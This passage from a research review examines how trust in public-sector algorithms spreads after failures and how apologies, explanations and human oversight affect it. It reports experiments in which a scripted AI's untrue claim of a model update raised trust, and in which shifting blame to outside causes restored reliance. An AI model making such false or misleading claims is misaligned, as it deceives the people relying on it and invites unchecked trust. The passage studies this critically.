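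In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants judged all AIs and all humans. One AI's bad behaviour still counted against AIs in general, but one human's bad behaviour no longer counted against humans in general. Similarity explains this fairly well, since personal assistants are a narrow group and humans are not. But caseworkers are a narrow group too, so one who acts in bad faith might damage trust in other caseworkers about as much as a bad algorithm damages trust in other algorithms. Longoni and colleagues did find a gap between algorithms and officials in similar jobs, but their stories described wrong calculations, whereas Manoli and colleagues described sabotage. The gap may therefore be clearer for competence violations than for integrity violations, although the two teams also asked different questions.

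People differ in how far they generalise from one failure. In a study of 400 people, Longoni and colleagues first measured discomfort with new technology on a five-point scale. The difference in how far people generalised from an algorithm's failure and from a person's was statistically significant only among those who scored above 3.17, a little below the average of 3.41.

### What a promise of human oversight does

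Longoni and colleagues also tested whether human oversight changes the result, with 304 online workers in three groups. Everyone read that 35 to 40% of disability benefit calculations are inaccurate. Two groups then read that Michigan had used an algorithm and that a state review had found most of its calculations wrong. The third group read the same account with a person in place of the algorithm.

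Participants next imagined that Ohio was going to calculate disability benefits. Depending on their group, they were told that the final decision would be made by an algorithm, by a person, or by a person using an algorithm's initial calculation. The average ratings of how likely Ohio was to make mistakes were 5.39 for the algorithm alone, 4.60 for the person alone and 4.30 for the person assisted by an algorithm. The difference between the last two ratings could be due to chance. The gap between the algorithm alone and the person assisted by an algorithm was 0.81 standard deviations, which is large for this literature.

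The apparent lesson that an agency could protect itself from another agency's scandal by keeping an official in charge, and telling people so, depends heavily on how the study described the arrangement. Participants read that the combined arrangement was "augmented intelligence", which uses algorithms to enhance human intelligence, while the algorithm alone would "replace what human intelligence can do". The first description sounds better regardless of what happened in Michigan. Nothing in the story suggested that the official might be short of time or unable to see how the algorithm had reached its figure.

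Michigan's failed algorithm also had no overseer in the study's scenario, so participants could reason that Ohio had fixed what went wrong. In real failures, staff are often already involved. Staff were handling the cases in HMRC's travel-data enquiries when payments wrongly stopped, so a promise of human involvement would have offered those families little new. The study doesn't show what people think after a system fails with an official in charge of it. They might lose trust in other supervised systems too, or they might blame the official rather than the system.

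### Willingness to apply and trust in the agency

People who lose trust may not claim at all. In three of the studies in the table, Longoni and colleagues therefore asked people whether they would apply if they needed the service and their own state used an algorithm (or a person). Answers ran from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), so a higher number means less willingness.

For disability benefits, the averages were 3.15 after an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after a person's. For Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, an American cash aid programme, they were 3.97 and 2.93. For help from a state consumer protection agency, they were 4.36 and 3.56. Most of these averages are still on the willing side of the scale, but people were less willing after an algorithm's failure, by about half a point to a point each time. If this difference carried over to real claims, some people whom no algorithm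 had ever treated wrongly would lose out.

The mediation analyses suggest that transference explains only part of this. Expecting the second algorithm to fail accounted for 0.13 of the 0.52-point gap for disability benefits, 0.31 of 1.04 for family aid and 0.19 of 0.80 for consumer protection, or about 24% to 30% of each gap. An obvious possible explanation for the rest is that people would rather have a person handle their claim, whether or not they have heard about a failure. The studies can't test this, because every group read about a failure.

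The result on trust has the same problem. In a study of 200 people, Longoni and colleagues described a failure, by either an algorithm or a person, in a county police department's effort to monitor and prevent child abuse. Participants then rated how much they would trust the police in Rhode Island if that force used an algorithm (or a person). Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person, a difference of 1.13 standard deviations. The researchers take this effect, the largest of all, as a sign that transference may harm trust in government, but they measured trust in only one police force in another state.

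People also trust the police less when they merely hear that the police use AI. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, ran a national survey experiment between July 2020 and April 2021 and collected 18,758 responses. Each person answered one question about how much they trusted the people in charge of an institution to do what was best for society. In some versions of the question the institution used AI, but none mentioned an error.

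When the question mentioned AI, trust in the people who run police precincts fell from 4.53 to 3.73 on a seven-point scale, in those who run hospitals from 4.38 to 4.02, and in those who run companies from 3.76 to 3.34. The questions are worded too differently from Longoni and colleagues' to subtract one result from the other, but much of the 1.5-point gap in the Rhode Island study would probably have existed without any failure.

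For government agencies, by contrast, trust in the people who run them rose slightly when the agencies used AI, from 3.05 to 3.24. Collins and Jones find this puzzling and suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. The result also resembles the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, in which trust in government rose when people read only about AI's benefits. Findings about the police therefore seem a poor guide to benefit offices and tax authorities, and the Rhode Island figure is not an estimate of how a welfare scandal affects trust in the state.

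### Being on the receiving end of an algorithm

All of these participants read about algorithms, but in February 2023 other researchers began an experiment in which an algorithm appeared to make a decision about the participants themselves. They recruited American workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and surveyed them three times. The first survey asked how much the workers supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a human in public decisions, including granting parole, allocating food stamps, approving visas and sending out police patrols. The researchers invited 2,375 workers to take part in the paid work, and 1,502 completed the final survey.

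After the first survey, workers could take on a further job, either rating the tone of comments for $3 or cataloguing short texts for $1. An algorithm or a named member of staff then told each worker which job they had got, supposedly after assessing their suitability. In reality, the assignment was random and everyone did the same work. Workers given the lower-paid job missed out on $2 and were led to believe they had been judged less suitable for the better-paid one. When the researchers invited feedback, one worker wrote, "Algorithms have bugs sometimes. It's not my fault".

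For the other part of the experiment, each worker read eight expert comments as part of the job. Some workers read mostly optimistic predictions about AI, others read mostly pessimistic ones, and a comparison group read comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, the workers received the final survey, which appeared to come from an unrelated employer and repeated the questions about public policy.

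Getting the assignment from an algorithm made almost no difference to people's support for AI in public policy. The estimates ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on a standardised index, and none was statistically significant. Workers whom the algorithm had turned down for the better job were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work than people who had dealt with a member of staff. But they did not become more hostile to AI in government, even when the researchers asked them straight after the task. Most of them had noticed the algorithm's role, since 73% correctly named it as the decision-maker.

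Optimistic comments about AI raised support for it by 0.043 to 0.045 on the index, compared with comments about fashion, and the change was still there days later. The overall shift was small, but it was larger for some decisions. On where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, people who read optimistic comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI, and people who read pessimistic ones were 8 points less likely. The comments had little effect on opinions about using AI in decisions to punish individuals, such as parole, where people had opposed it most from the start.

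Comments influenced workers even when they contradicted the workers' existing views. Sceptics became more favourable after reading optimistic comments, and supporters became less favourable after reading pessimistic ones. Pessimistic comments had little effect on those who were already sceptical. Among workers who read mostly pessimistic comments, about a quarter found the one about racial discrimination and unfairness the most persuasive, which fits the strong reaction to bias that Schiff and colleagues found.

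### News coverage and personal experience

The two sets of experiments suggest that distrust spreads between systems mainly through what people read and hear. If so, a wrong payment could make one family distrust the benefits office without changing what they think of software elsewhere. The same error reported on a front page could make thousands of people doubt systems they have never dealt with. The wording of the story might also matter, since people generalised more from a miscalculation when Longoni and colleagues attributed it to an algorithm than when they attributed it to a company.

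This inference is tentative because the two sets of experiments differ in what they tested. Longoni and colleagues asked people about expected errors within minutes of showing them a story about a particular failure. The workers in the 2023 experiment read general predictions about AI, and the researchers measured support for using it rather than trust in an agency. Optimistic comments also changed opinions more than pessimistic ones did, while news about a scandal is nearly all pessimistic. The timing matters too, because only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly on AI in public policy. The researchers expect opinions to become harder to change if the subject becomes partisan.

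The personal experience was also mild. Losing $2 to a private employer's algorithm is much less serious than losing a month's benefit, and the algorithm hadn't clearly made a mistake. The researchers suggest that people may not connect their own dealings with an algorithm to questions of policy, or may do so only when the two uses are similar. If an algorithm wrongly refused someone a benefit, they might make the connection immediately.

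Other experiments find that people's direct experience with one algorithm affects their use of other algorithms. In *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), people worked with several algorithms on different tasks. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), poor performance by one algorithm made participants less willing to use unrelated ones. This finding concerns reliance, and the workers in the 2023 experiment also changed their behaviour without changing their opinions about policy.

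Biswas and colleagues found that people's beliefs about a single system's accuracy carried over from one task to the next. They had 240 people use a simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images, and repeatedly asked participants how accurate they thought it was. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. People also adjusted their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified. If citizens do the same, a run of correct payments would restore their confidence slowly.

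A benefits claimant usually falls between these cases. If Universal Credit underpays her and the DWP's fraud model later flags her claim for an advance, the software differs but the department is the same. The 2023 experiment suggests that little of her distrust would carry over from one system to the other, while the results of Biswas and colleagues suggest that some would if she sees them as one system. None of these experiments followed people whom an agency had actually wronged, or compared trust in other systems before and after a real scandal. National polls could supply part of that comparison, though they also reflect other events in the same years.

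## Can an apology or an account of what went wrong restore trust?

After a wrong decision, an agency can write to the person affected to apologise, deny the mistake, blame somebody else or promise to do better, and it can then make correct decisions until trust returns. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly with advice software, chatbots and robots. Some messages raise trust within a short experiment. In one of the better-controlled studies, the most effective message was a false claim that the system had been updated. Correct results also restore trust, but that may be slow for a citizen who gets only a few decisions a year.

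### Apologies between people

Research on trust repair began with trust between people. An apology expresses regret and accepts some responsibility, a denial rejects responsibility, and a promise is about future behavior.

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared apology with denial. Participants watched an interview with an applicant for an accounting job who had allegedly filed an incorrect tax return for a client in an earlier job. The allegation was either that the applicant had not known the tax rules well enough or that the applicant had broken them on purpose to please the client. Participants trusted the applicant more after an apology than after a denial when the allegation was ignorance, and the reverse when it was dishonesty.

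The usual explanation is that an apology both admits guilt and signals regret, and people weigh these differently depending on the violation. Someone who has done difficult work well has shown that they can do it, and one mistake doesn't disprove that, so admitting an error of skill does little damage to trust and the regret counts in their favour. But most people think an honest person would never cheat a client, so admitting to it even once does serious damage, and regret does little to offset it.

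By this logic an agency should apologise for a miscalculated payment and contest any claim that it broke the law, but denial has an advantage only while the claim remains unproven. When Kim and colleagues later gave participants evidence that the applicant was guilty, an apology worked better. Auditors, courts and ombudsmen can establish what a public agency did, sometimes years afterwards, and the citizen often knows the facts already, as Tess knew what she had earned. A denial is unlikely to persuade a claimant whose payslips contradict the department's figure.

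Two years later the same group studied apologies that also assigned blame. After a competence violation, people trusted the person more if he took all the blame. After an integrity violation, they trusted him more if he put part of the blame on circumstances, such as pressure from a boss.

It is unclear how this applies to software, which has no motives. People will probably suspect prejudice if an official keeps rejecting claims from one ethnic group, but they may see a technical fault if a model does the same. An apology could then work as it does for a mistake of skill.

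### A biased shortlist and an apology

Researchers in Germany tested something close to this with an online hiring task. Participants imagined they were recruiting trainees for an insurance company. In each of 12 rounds, they received a shortlist of six to eight applicants, with pictures and details such as grades and experience. Half believed a colleague had drawn up the shortlists, and the other half believed an automated system had. Participants rated their trust and decided whether to accept each list.

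The company's stated goals included diversity. In rounds five to eight, the shortlists were mostly men, although about as many women had applied. Before round nine, all participants received a message about the bias, which read in part "We were made aware of this issue and it has been solved". It also included an apology and an assurance that future shortlists should follow the company's goals again. The table shows how often people accepted the lists.

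| Rounds | Colleague's shortlists accepted | System's shortlists accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (balanced) | 73% | 69% |
| 5 to 8 (mostly men) | 27% | 28% |
| 9 to 12 (after the message) | 73% | 69% |

Acceptance therefore fell and recovered by almost the same amount for the system and the colleague, but trust ratings did not. Participants initially trusted the colleague more, and rated the system lower for ability but higher for integrity. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the biased lists reduced trust in the colleague more than trust in the system, and the colleague's trustworthiness ratings dropped below the system's. Trust in the colleague also rose more after the message.

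Trust in the colleague may have recovered more simply because it had fallen further. The researchers also suggest that people expect a colleague to learn from a mistake but think software stays the same until somebody replaces it. The smaller fall in trust in the system fits the idea that people suspect less intention behind a machine's bias. However, it seems to conflict with the experiment by Mok and colleagues, whose participants rated a biased model lower than a biased analyst. Those participants judged predictions about strangers' loans, whereas here people were using the lists to do a job.

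The experiment can't show what effect the message had, because everyone received it just as the shortlists became balanced. Participants could see the applicants, so they may have started accepting the lists again because the lists were fair. They may also have understood "solved" differently for a colleague, who might have had some training, than for a system, which its developers would need to repair. The message mentioned neither training nor repair. The 121 people in the final sample were mostly psychology students.

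If an agency warns people that its system can make errors, a later repair message may work better, but the evidence for this is thin. The researchers told some participants at the start that the system usually did good work but could make errors. The warning did not reduce the fall in trust when the biased lists arrived, and if anything ratings fell further. After the repair message, though, people who had been warned accepted the system's lists 74% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. Perhaps people who know that a system can get worse also find it easier to believe that it can get better. However, the researchers had excluded 44 people for misremembering whether they had been warned, and the matching pattern in the trust ratings mostly disappeared when they put excluded participants back into the analysis.

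### Apology, denial, promise and update

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, included a group that received no message. They recruited 300 people online and asked half to identify shapes and half to identify animals, with help from an AI whose answers the researchers had scripted. Some items were familiar, such as a triangle or a dog. Others were little-known animals, such as the markhor (a wild goat), or shapes the researchers had invented, so participants could only guess or trust the AI.

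The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Participants rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale after each set of ten. Between the first and second ratings, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shapes task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animals task.

Before the last stage, most participants saw one of four messages from the AI. Each message acknowledged that the participant's trust had suffered and ended with the hope of regaining it. The middle part was an apology, a denial of fault, a promise to do better or a notice that the underlying model had been updated. A six-second wait followed the update notice to make it more convincing.

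The table shows each message's estimated effect on final trust, compared with no message. Pareek and colleagues published differences between pairs of conditions, and the figures for the apology, promise and denial were calculated from these by subtraction.

| Message | Shapes task | Animals task |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
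| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update notice did better than silence, the promise and the denial in both tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. The apology clearly did better than the denial, but the researchers don't list its lead over silence as significant. With only 30 people per message in each task, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Participants' comments help to explain the order. Several thought a technical improvement would make the AI more accurate, while some found a promise from a machine empty. After the apology, some thought the AI seemed regretful and gave it another chance, while others pointed out that software has no feelings. The denial looked like deception because participants had just watched the AI misidentify common shapes and animals. Denial failed for the same reason in the job interview experiment once the evidence came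 out.

The update notice raised trust above its level before the errors, although the AI was exactly as accurate in the last stage as in the first, and just as accurate for people who received no message. An untrue sentence about a technical fix therefore added about 0.7 points to trust on a seven-point scale. An agency could send claimants the same sentence at almost no cost. Some carers missed out on money because the Universal Credit software ignored information the department already held. They would have good reason to trust the system more if somebody had rewritten that rule, but the message would raise their trust just as much if nobody had and they were still losing money.

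Pareek and colleagues also found that people used the AI's answers on familiar items to judge its answers on unfamiliar ones. The odds that a participant accepted the AI's answer on an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times higher if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. A claimant may judge a monthly statement in a similar way. She can check the wages but probably not the taper or the deductions, so a wrong wage figure could make her doubt the whole calculation, and a correct one could reassure her about parts that are wrong.

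Other studies of apologies have found mixed results. In *Having The Right Attitude*, a study of robots, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three earlier experiments in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't and one in which it damaged it. In an experiment reported in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant, and trusted it more if it acknowledged its mistakes than if it made no attempt to repair trust. This result is more favourable than the one for apologies in the shapes and animals tasks, perhaps because a builder who learns that an instruction was wrong can take the piece off and continue.

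The kind of mistake seems to affect what people want from an apology. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reports an experiment in which 162 online workers compared three kinds of apology from a chatbot: a routine one, one that explained the error and one that acknowledged its emotional effect. They generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured the acknowledgement of emotional effect when the mistake was biased, and had no clear preference when the chatbot had made something up. A person can prefer one apology to another without trusting the sender any more. Still, a detailed explanation of a data-matching fault may be a poor response to someone whom an agency has treated as a fraudster because of her nationality.

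### Blaming an outside cause

Agencies can often point to an outside cause, such as an employer's false report or another department's data. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, describes two experiments on whether such an explanation helps restore trust. The numbers below come from that summary, and OwnYourAI has some interest in reporting clear results because it sells AI advice.

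Participants estimated people's weight from pictures, which has a correct answer, or rated their attractiveness, which doesn't. They received advice from an AI or a human expert. After several good estimates, the adviser made an obvious error, then either did not apologize, apologized without giving a cause, or apologized and blamed its own limitations or something external. The internal cause given for the AI's error was that the tool did not yet support certain features in the picture, and the external cause was that the information fed into it had not included similar images.

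The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the adviser's. Someone who first guesses 60 kg, receives advice of 80 kg and settles on 70 kg has a reliance score of 0.5. After an error and an apology, the score fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human expert. A plain apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. In the weight task, blaming an outside cause restored reliance more than admitting a limitation did, and it worked better for the AI than for the human. In the attractiveness task, giving a cause did not improve reliance.

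This is the opposite of the advice for people, who do better to accept the blame for mistakes of skill. The suggested reason is that people think a machine's ability is fixed. They expect a colleague who admits he didn't know a rule to learn it, but they expect a tool's limitation to remain. An error with an outside cause doesn't reveal a limitation in the tool, so its next estimate still seems worth using.

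*How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* (2021) supports this account with an investment game of 40 choices, in which an AI agent advised participants, got it wrong and then apologised. People regained more trust in a machine-like agent if it blamed an outside cause, and more trust in a human-like agent if it blamed itself. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a smaller study, had a different result. Its 37 participants thought an AI agent more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors if it sincerely accepted blame than if it blamed others. Two differences might explain this. The agents may have seemed fairly human, since the work concerns voice interactions, and the study measured impressions of the agent, whereas the weight-guessing experiments measured use of its advice. The sample is too small to give either explanation much support.

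Blaming something outside the software can mislead people even if every word is true. The missing images in the weight task were outside the model, but somebody had chosen the training pictures. For a citizen, the important question is whether the cause lay outside the agency, because the agency owes her a correct decision. HMRC could truthfully have told families that the travel records were incomplete, but a letter that mentioned only the records would have left out that HMRC had also removed the payroll check that might have caught many of the errors. In Tess's case the employer did file a false report, but the DWP had the legal power to look at her payslips, and it was up to the department whether to use it.

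An apology is also dangerous when it restores people's reliance on a system that is no more accurate than before, because it encourages them to stop checking. The claimant in Mears's research who checked her statement every month was doing unpaid work for the department, but the checking protected her. If a reassuring letter had persuaded her to stop, the next wrong deduction might have gone unnoticed until the rent was due.

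According to OwnYourAI, the researchers accept that an apology which wrongly blames outside causes might be permissible in some settings, such as a navigation aid that has to keep drivers calm. This hardly applies to benefits or tax, where a claimant who has received the wrong amount needs to know who made the mistake so that she can ask the right office to correct it.

It also matters who sends the apology. In an online experiment with mixed teams of people and AI, participants tended to assign more responsibility to the AI after it apologised, and less to the humans. If that holds for public services, an automated apology in a claimant's online account could draw blame away from the managers who chose the system. Some philosophers argue that a chatbot cannot apologise at all, because it is not a moral agent and cannot mean what it says. An agency avoids this objection if a named official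 writes the apology and has the authority to act on it.

### Early errors and repeated errors

The effect of a mistake also depends on when it happens. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to assess 14 legal cases, each time before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. The algorithm made an error either early or late. Participants' stated trust fell after both errors and soon recovered, but their reliance on the advice fell significantly only after the early one. This is another case in which trust and reliance did not change together, and it suggests that a good record gives a system some protection when it later makes a mistake.

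Many people first deal with a benefit system just after losing a job or becoming ill, so an error in the first payment may be especially damaging to their trust in the agency. The timing of the repair may also matter, since early acknowledgement tended to work better than late acknowledgement in the LEGO experiment.

Trust is harder to restore after repeated errors. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported an experiment with 240 people in which a robot tried apologies, denials, explanations and promises, but none fully repaired trust after three mistakes. An apology implies that the sender will try not to repeat the mistake, so each further mistake makes the next apology harder to believe. Tess had lost money to an employer's reporting error three times, and she would have had reason to discount a third letter.

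### How long recovery might take

A simple rule makes it possible to work out how quickly correct decisions could repair the damage. Suppose that trust is a number from 0 to 1, and that after each decision

new trust = old trust + rate × (outcome − old trust)

where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error. Trust moves part of the way towards the latest outcome, and the rate sets how far. It is a common form of learning rule in psychology, close to one that Rescorla and Wagner proposed in 1972 for how animals learn to expect food or a shock. To allow for the idea that errors count for more than successes, the rate can be higher after an error.

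The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A citizen's trust starts at 0.8, and her loss rate for errors is 0.4, while her gain rate for correct decisions is 0.1. One error reduces her trust by 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, to 0.48. The next correct decision adds 0.1 × 0.52, which raises it to 0.532. Each later correct decision adds a little less, because the gain is a tenth of the remaining gap between her trust and 1. After nine correct decisions her trust is 0.799, just below its starting level, and the tenth raises it to 0.819.

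If trust recovers over ten decisions, the same error could take five years to fade for someone who hears from the tax office twice a year, but ten months for a Universal Credit claimant who receives a decision every month.

The rule also gives the level at which average trust settles if the system keeps making errors at a steady rate. With equal rates for gains and losses, that level is the share of decisions that are correct, or 0.8 for a system that is right 80% of the time. With the unequal rates above, trust in the same system would settle at 0.5, and trust in one that is right 95% of the time would settle at about 0.83. Someone who reacts more strongly to errors than to correct decisions will therefore trust a system less than its accuracy suggests, which may be sensible if an error can cost her a month's income.

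A message could change the calculation in two ways. If an apology halved the loss rate to 0.2, trust would fall only to 0.64 and recover after six correct decisions. If it didn't reduce the initial fall but made people give later correct decisions twice the weight, recovery would take five. The rule alone can't explain Pareek and colleagues' results, because their participants saw identical accuracy but ended with different levels of trust. The messages either changed how people interpreted the evidence or raised trust directly.

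Published models share the rule's basic idea that trust depends on previous trust and recent performance. Lee and Moray built one in 1992 from an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pumps sometimes failed. The model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2021) instead keeps, in effect, running totals for successes and failures, and trust is the success total divided by the sum of the two. A failure can add more to its total than a success adds to the other.

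The difference matters for citizens with a long history. Suppose a correct decision adds 1 and an error adds 4, keeping the four-to-one ratio of the earlier example. A person with totals of 8 and 2 has trust of 0.8, and one error lowers it to 0.57. A person with totals of 80 and 20 also has trust of 0.8, but the same error lowers it only to 0.77. Under the simpler rule, both would fall to 0.48. The table compares how many correct decisions each approach requires to bring trust back to 0.8.

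| Illustrative case | Simple rule | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| After one error | 10 | 16 |
| After three errors in a row | 14 | 48 |

The running totals fit two of the findings on timing and repetition better than the simple rule does. Early errors do more harm because there is less history to offset them, as in the legal cases. Every further error adds its full weight, which is closer to what happened with the robot. The simple rule understates the harm of repeated errors because it treats a third consecutive error as only a small addition to the first two. Neither approach has been fitted to citizens' dealings with an agency, and the true rates could be very different. In the hiring experiment, people returned to accepting shortlists at the old rate within four rounds. Under the simple rule, returning from 0.48 to 0.8 in four steps would take a gain rate of about 0.21, twice the figure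 in the example.

### From advice tasks to compulsory decisions

All of these models assume that a person knows whether each decision was right, as the participants identifying familiar animals did. A citizen can tell that a payment hasn't arrived, but she may not know whether a tax assessment is correct, and she is likely to notice errors that cost her money sooner than errors in her favour. A correct refusal may feel like another mistake. Routine correct payments may do little for trust if she never thinks about them, so recovery could take longer than the models predict.

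The experiments also involve much less harm. Participants lose nothing from bad advice about a wild goat, but someone who borrowed money for food because of a wrong payment will still be repaying the loan after the agency apologises. None of the experiments included repayment or compensation, which often matter more than wording in real cases.

Caseworkers are more like the participants, since they do receive advice from software. If a supplier tells them that a risk model has been updated, they may well start following it again, as participants did in the shapes and animals tasks. That would be a problem if the update had not fixed the fault. Managers could guard against this by showing staff test results from before and after the change.

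The experiments offer the least guidance on the most serious failures. Most of them concern violations of competence, such as wrong identifications, estimates or instructions. The hiring task did involve discrimination, but its participants were choosing among applicants and had not been passed over by the system themselves. No participant had to decide whether to trust a government that had pursued them for money they didn't owe. In such cases, an apology usually comes years later, along with court rulings, inquiries and compensation.

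## Does trust rise when a person explains or reviews an automated decision?

People who receive a wrong decision often want to speak to an official, who might explain how the software reached its result or review the case and change it. Agencies also promise in advance that a human is always involved, to prevent distrust. Explanations, reviews and promises have quite different effects in experiments. Explanations raise trust or perceived fairness fairly consistently. The promise helps in some experiments and makes almost no difference in others. People say they would prefer a human reviewer, but this is weak evidence that a review would restore their trust.

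In most of these experiments, participants read about a refusal, a fraud check or a general policy, with no suggestion that the agency made a mistake. The results therefore mostly concern trust in a procedure that people have no particular reason to doubt. One exception is *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), in which a human adviser makes the mistake and AI catches it.

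### Explaining the decision

An agency can be open about an algorithm by letting outsiders inspect it, which researchers call accessibility, or by telling people why it produced a particular result, which they call explainability. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested both with two invented cases: a denied visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have much more.

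Explaining the result raised trust more than giving people access to the algorithm, which seems plausible because few visa applicants could use the source code. The explanation also raised trust in the official who used the software. But the effects were not consistent across the two cases. An explanation that satisfies a visa applicant may not satisfy someone suspected of fraud, and suspicions of fraud have caused some of the worst scandals.

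Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025, and FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanations again raised trust, but unlike Grimmelikhuijsen, Fang and colleagues found that access to the algorithm also mattered. The results may differ because people who will never read the code are still reassured that somebody else can, but that is a guess.

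Two Dutch experiments tested explanations of a less serious kind of output, the recommendations that a police system gives to citizens. Representative samples saw a mock version of the system. In the first experiment, with 717 people, some participants received an explanation of the procedure, some the rationale for the recommendation, and some both. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that any of these raised trust, and that people were also more likely to follow the recommendation.

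The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested how specific instructions for getting the result a citizen wanted affected trust. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier summary of the same research, describes the effect as "limited but real".

The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an agency could raise trust with an explanation that tells people nothing. This would be uncomfortably close to the false update notice in Pareek and colleagues' experiment, which raised trust in an AI that had not improved.

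### Reasons in a refusal letter

A large German experiment can partly test this idea because it included an explanation with almost no content. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people three cases in which someone had made a request to a public body. An asylum seeker in Cologne wanted to move to a reception centre in Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a business psychology graduate wanted to take a master's degree in psychology.

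Each participant saw one of five kinds of letter. In the daycare case, the first told the mother only that the authority could not offer her a place. The second added that the allocation followed the applicable regulations. The third gave the general rule, which took account of capacity, distance from home and the starting date. The last two also applied the rule to her case. One said she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away, and the other said the centres she had chosen had no free places.

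Half of the participants saw letters signed by an official. The others saw unsigned letters that opened by stating that the decision was entirely automated. Everyone rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, both on a seven-point scale. Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings.

The table shows how far each kind of letter scored above or below a signed letter with no reasons. The figures are sums of the estimates in Henning and Langenbach's statistical model, which combines the three cases.

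| Reasons in the letter | Official's signature | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| Rule and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| Rule and the cause of this result | +0.82 | +0.64 |

When the letters gave no reasons, people rated the signed letter more than half a point fairer than the automated one. When the letters gave reasons specific to the applicant, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. An automated letter that gave the specific cause also scored well above a signed letter that gave no reasons. If these ratings carry over to real letters, an agency with limited staff time would do better to have its software state the reasons in each case than to have officials sign letters without them.

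The sentence about regulations told the applicant nothing but still added 0.3 to 0.4 points, which supports the suspicion that people reward the effort. In the university case, people rated that sentence about as fair as a specific reason when an official had signed the letter. Overall, though, specific reasons added roughly twice as much as the regulations sentence when the letter was signed, and four times as much when it wasn't. So people did notice content, and more so when they thought no human had made the decision.

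The results also varied by case. In the asylum and university cases, specific reasons narrowed the gap in fairness ratings between human and automated decisions until it could be due to chance. In the daycare case, people still rated the human decision 0.26 to 0.36 points fairer. Only in that case did the kind of specific reason matter, and people preferred to read that the centres were full. Perhaps a parent who reads that she should have looked further from home feels that the authority is blaming her.

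Henning and Langenbach measured fairness, which tends to go together with trust but isn't the same thing, and their letters contained no mistakes. An explanation of a wrong decision may work differently, because it can reveal the error. Suppose the DWP had told Tess that her payment had fallen because her employer had reported double pay. She would have known that the figure was wrong. Her trust in the system might well have fallen, but the explanation would have been the most useful thing the department could have sent her.

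For this reason, a rise in trust is a doubtful measure of a good explanation. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that researchers should instead study explanations in relation to people's right to contest the decision. On this view, an explanation should cover both the result and why the agency built and used the system. Someone with a wrong payment needs an explanation of the result to challenge the figure. The agency's reasons for using the system would be more useful to someone who, like the people with debts in New South Wales, doubts that the agency should have automated the decision at all.

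### Who gives the explanation

These experiments don't show whether it helps to hear the explanation from a person, because none of them compared an automated decision explained by a caseworker with the same decision explained by software. In the police experiments, the system supplied the explanation itself. Henning and Langenbach came closest to varying the explainer, but a signature on their letters meant that an official had both made the decision and given the reasons. The gap in fairness between signed and automated letters therefore can't be attributed to the explainer.

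A letter is also a poor substitute for a conversation. Henning and Langenbach note that in earlier research, explanations could reduce trust in automated decisions if they were too long or complicated. A caseworker, unlike a letter, can notice when someone doesn't understand and explain again. She can also admit that she doesn't know why the system produced a figure. That might damage trust in the system, and perhaps in her, but it would be more honest than fluently explaining the general rule.

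In one set of consumer experiments, believing that an explanation was available made people feel that they understood an algorithm, even though they hadn't read the explanation. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. Similarly, a claimant who knows that she could ring the office for an explanation might feel reassured and never ring, even if her payment was wrong.

### Promising that a human is involved

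Many governments promise that software will never make the final decision. They usually say that a "human in the loop" monitors or approves what the system produces. Citizens normally have to take this promise of human oversight on trust because they can't see the official at work.

*The Importance of the Assurance That "Humans Are Still in the Decision Loop"* (Aoki, 2021), an online experiment on nursing care, is evidence that promising to keep humans involved in decisions matters for public trust in AI. Henning and Langenbach also cite earlier German research in which greater human oversight made automated public decisions seem fairer.

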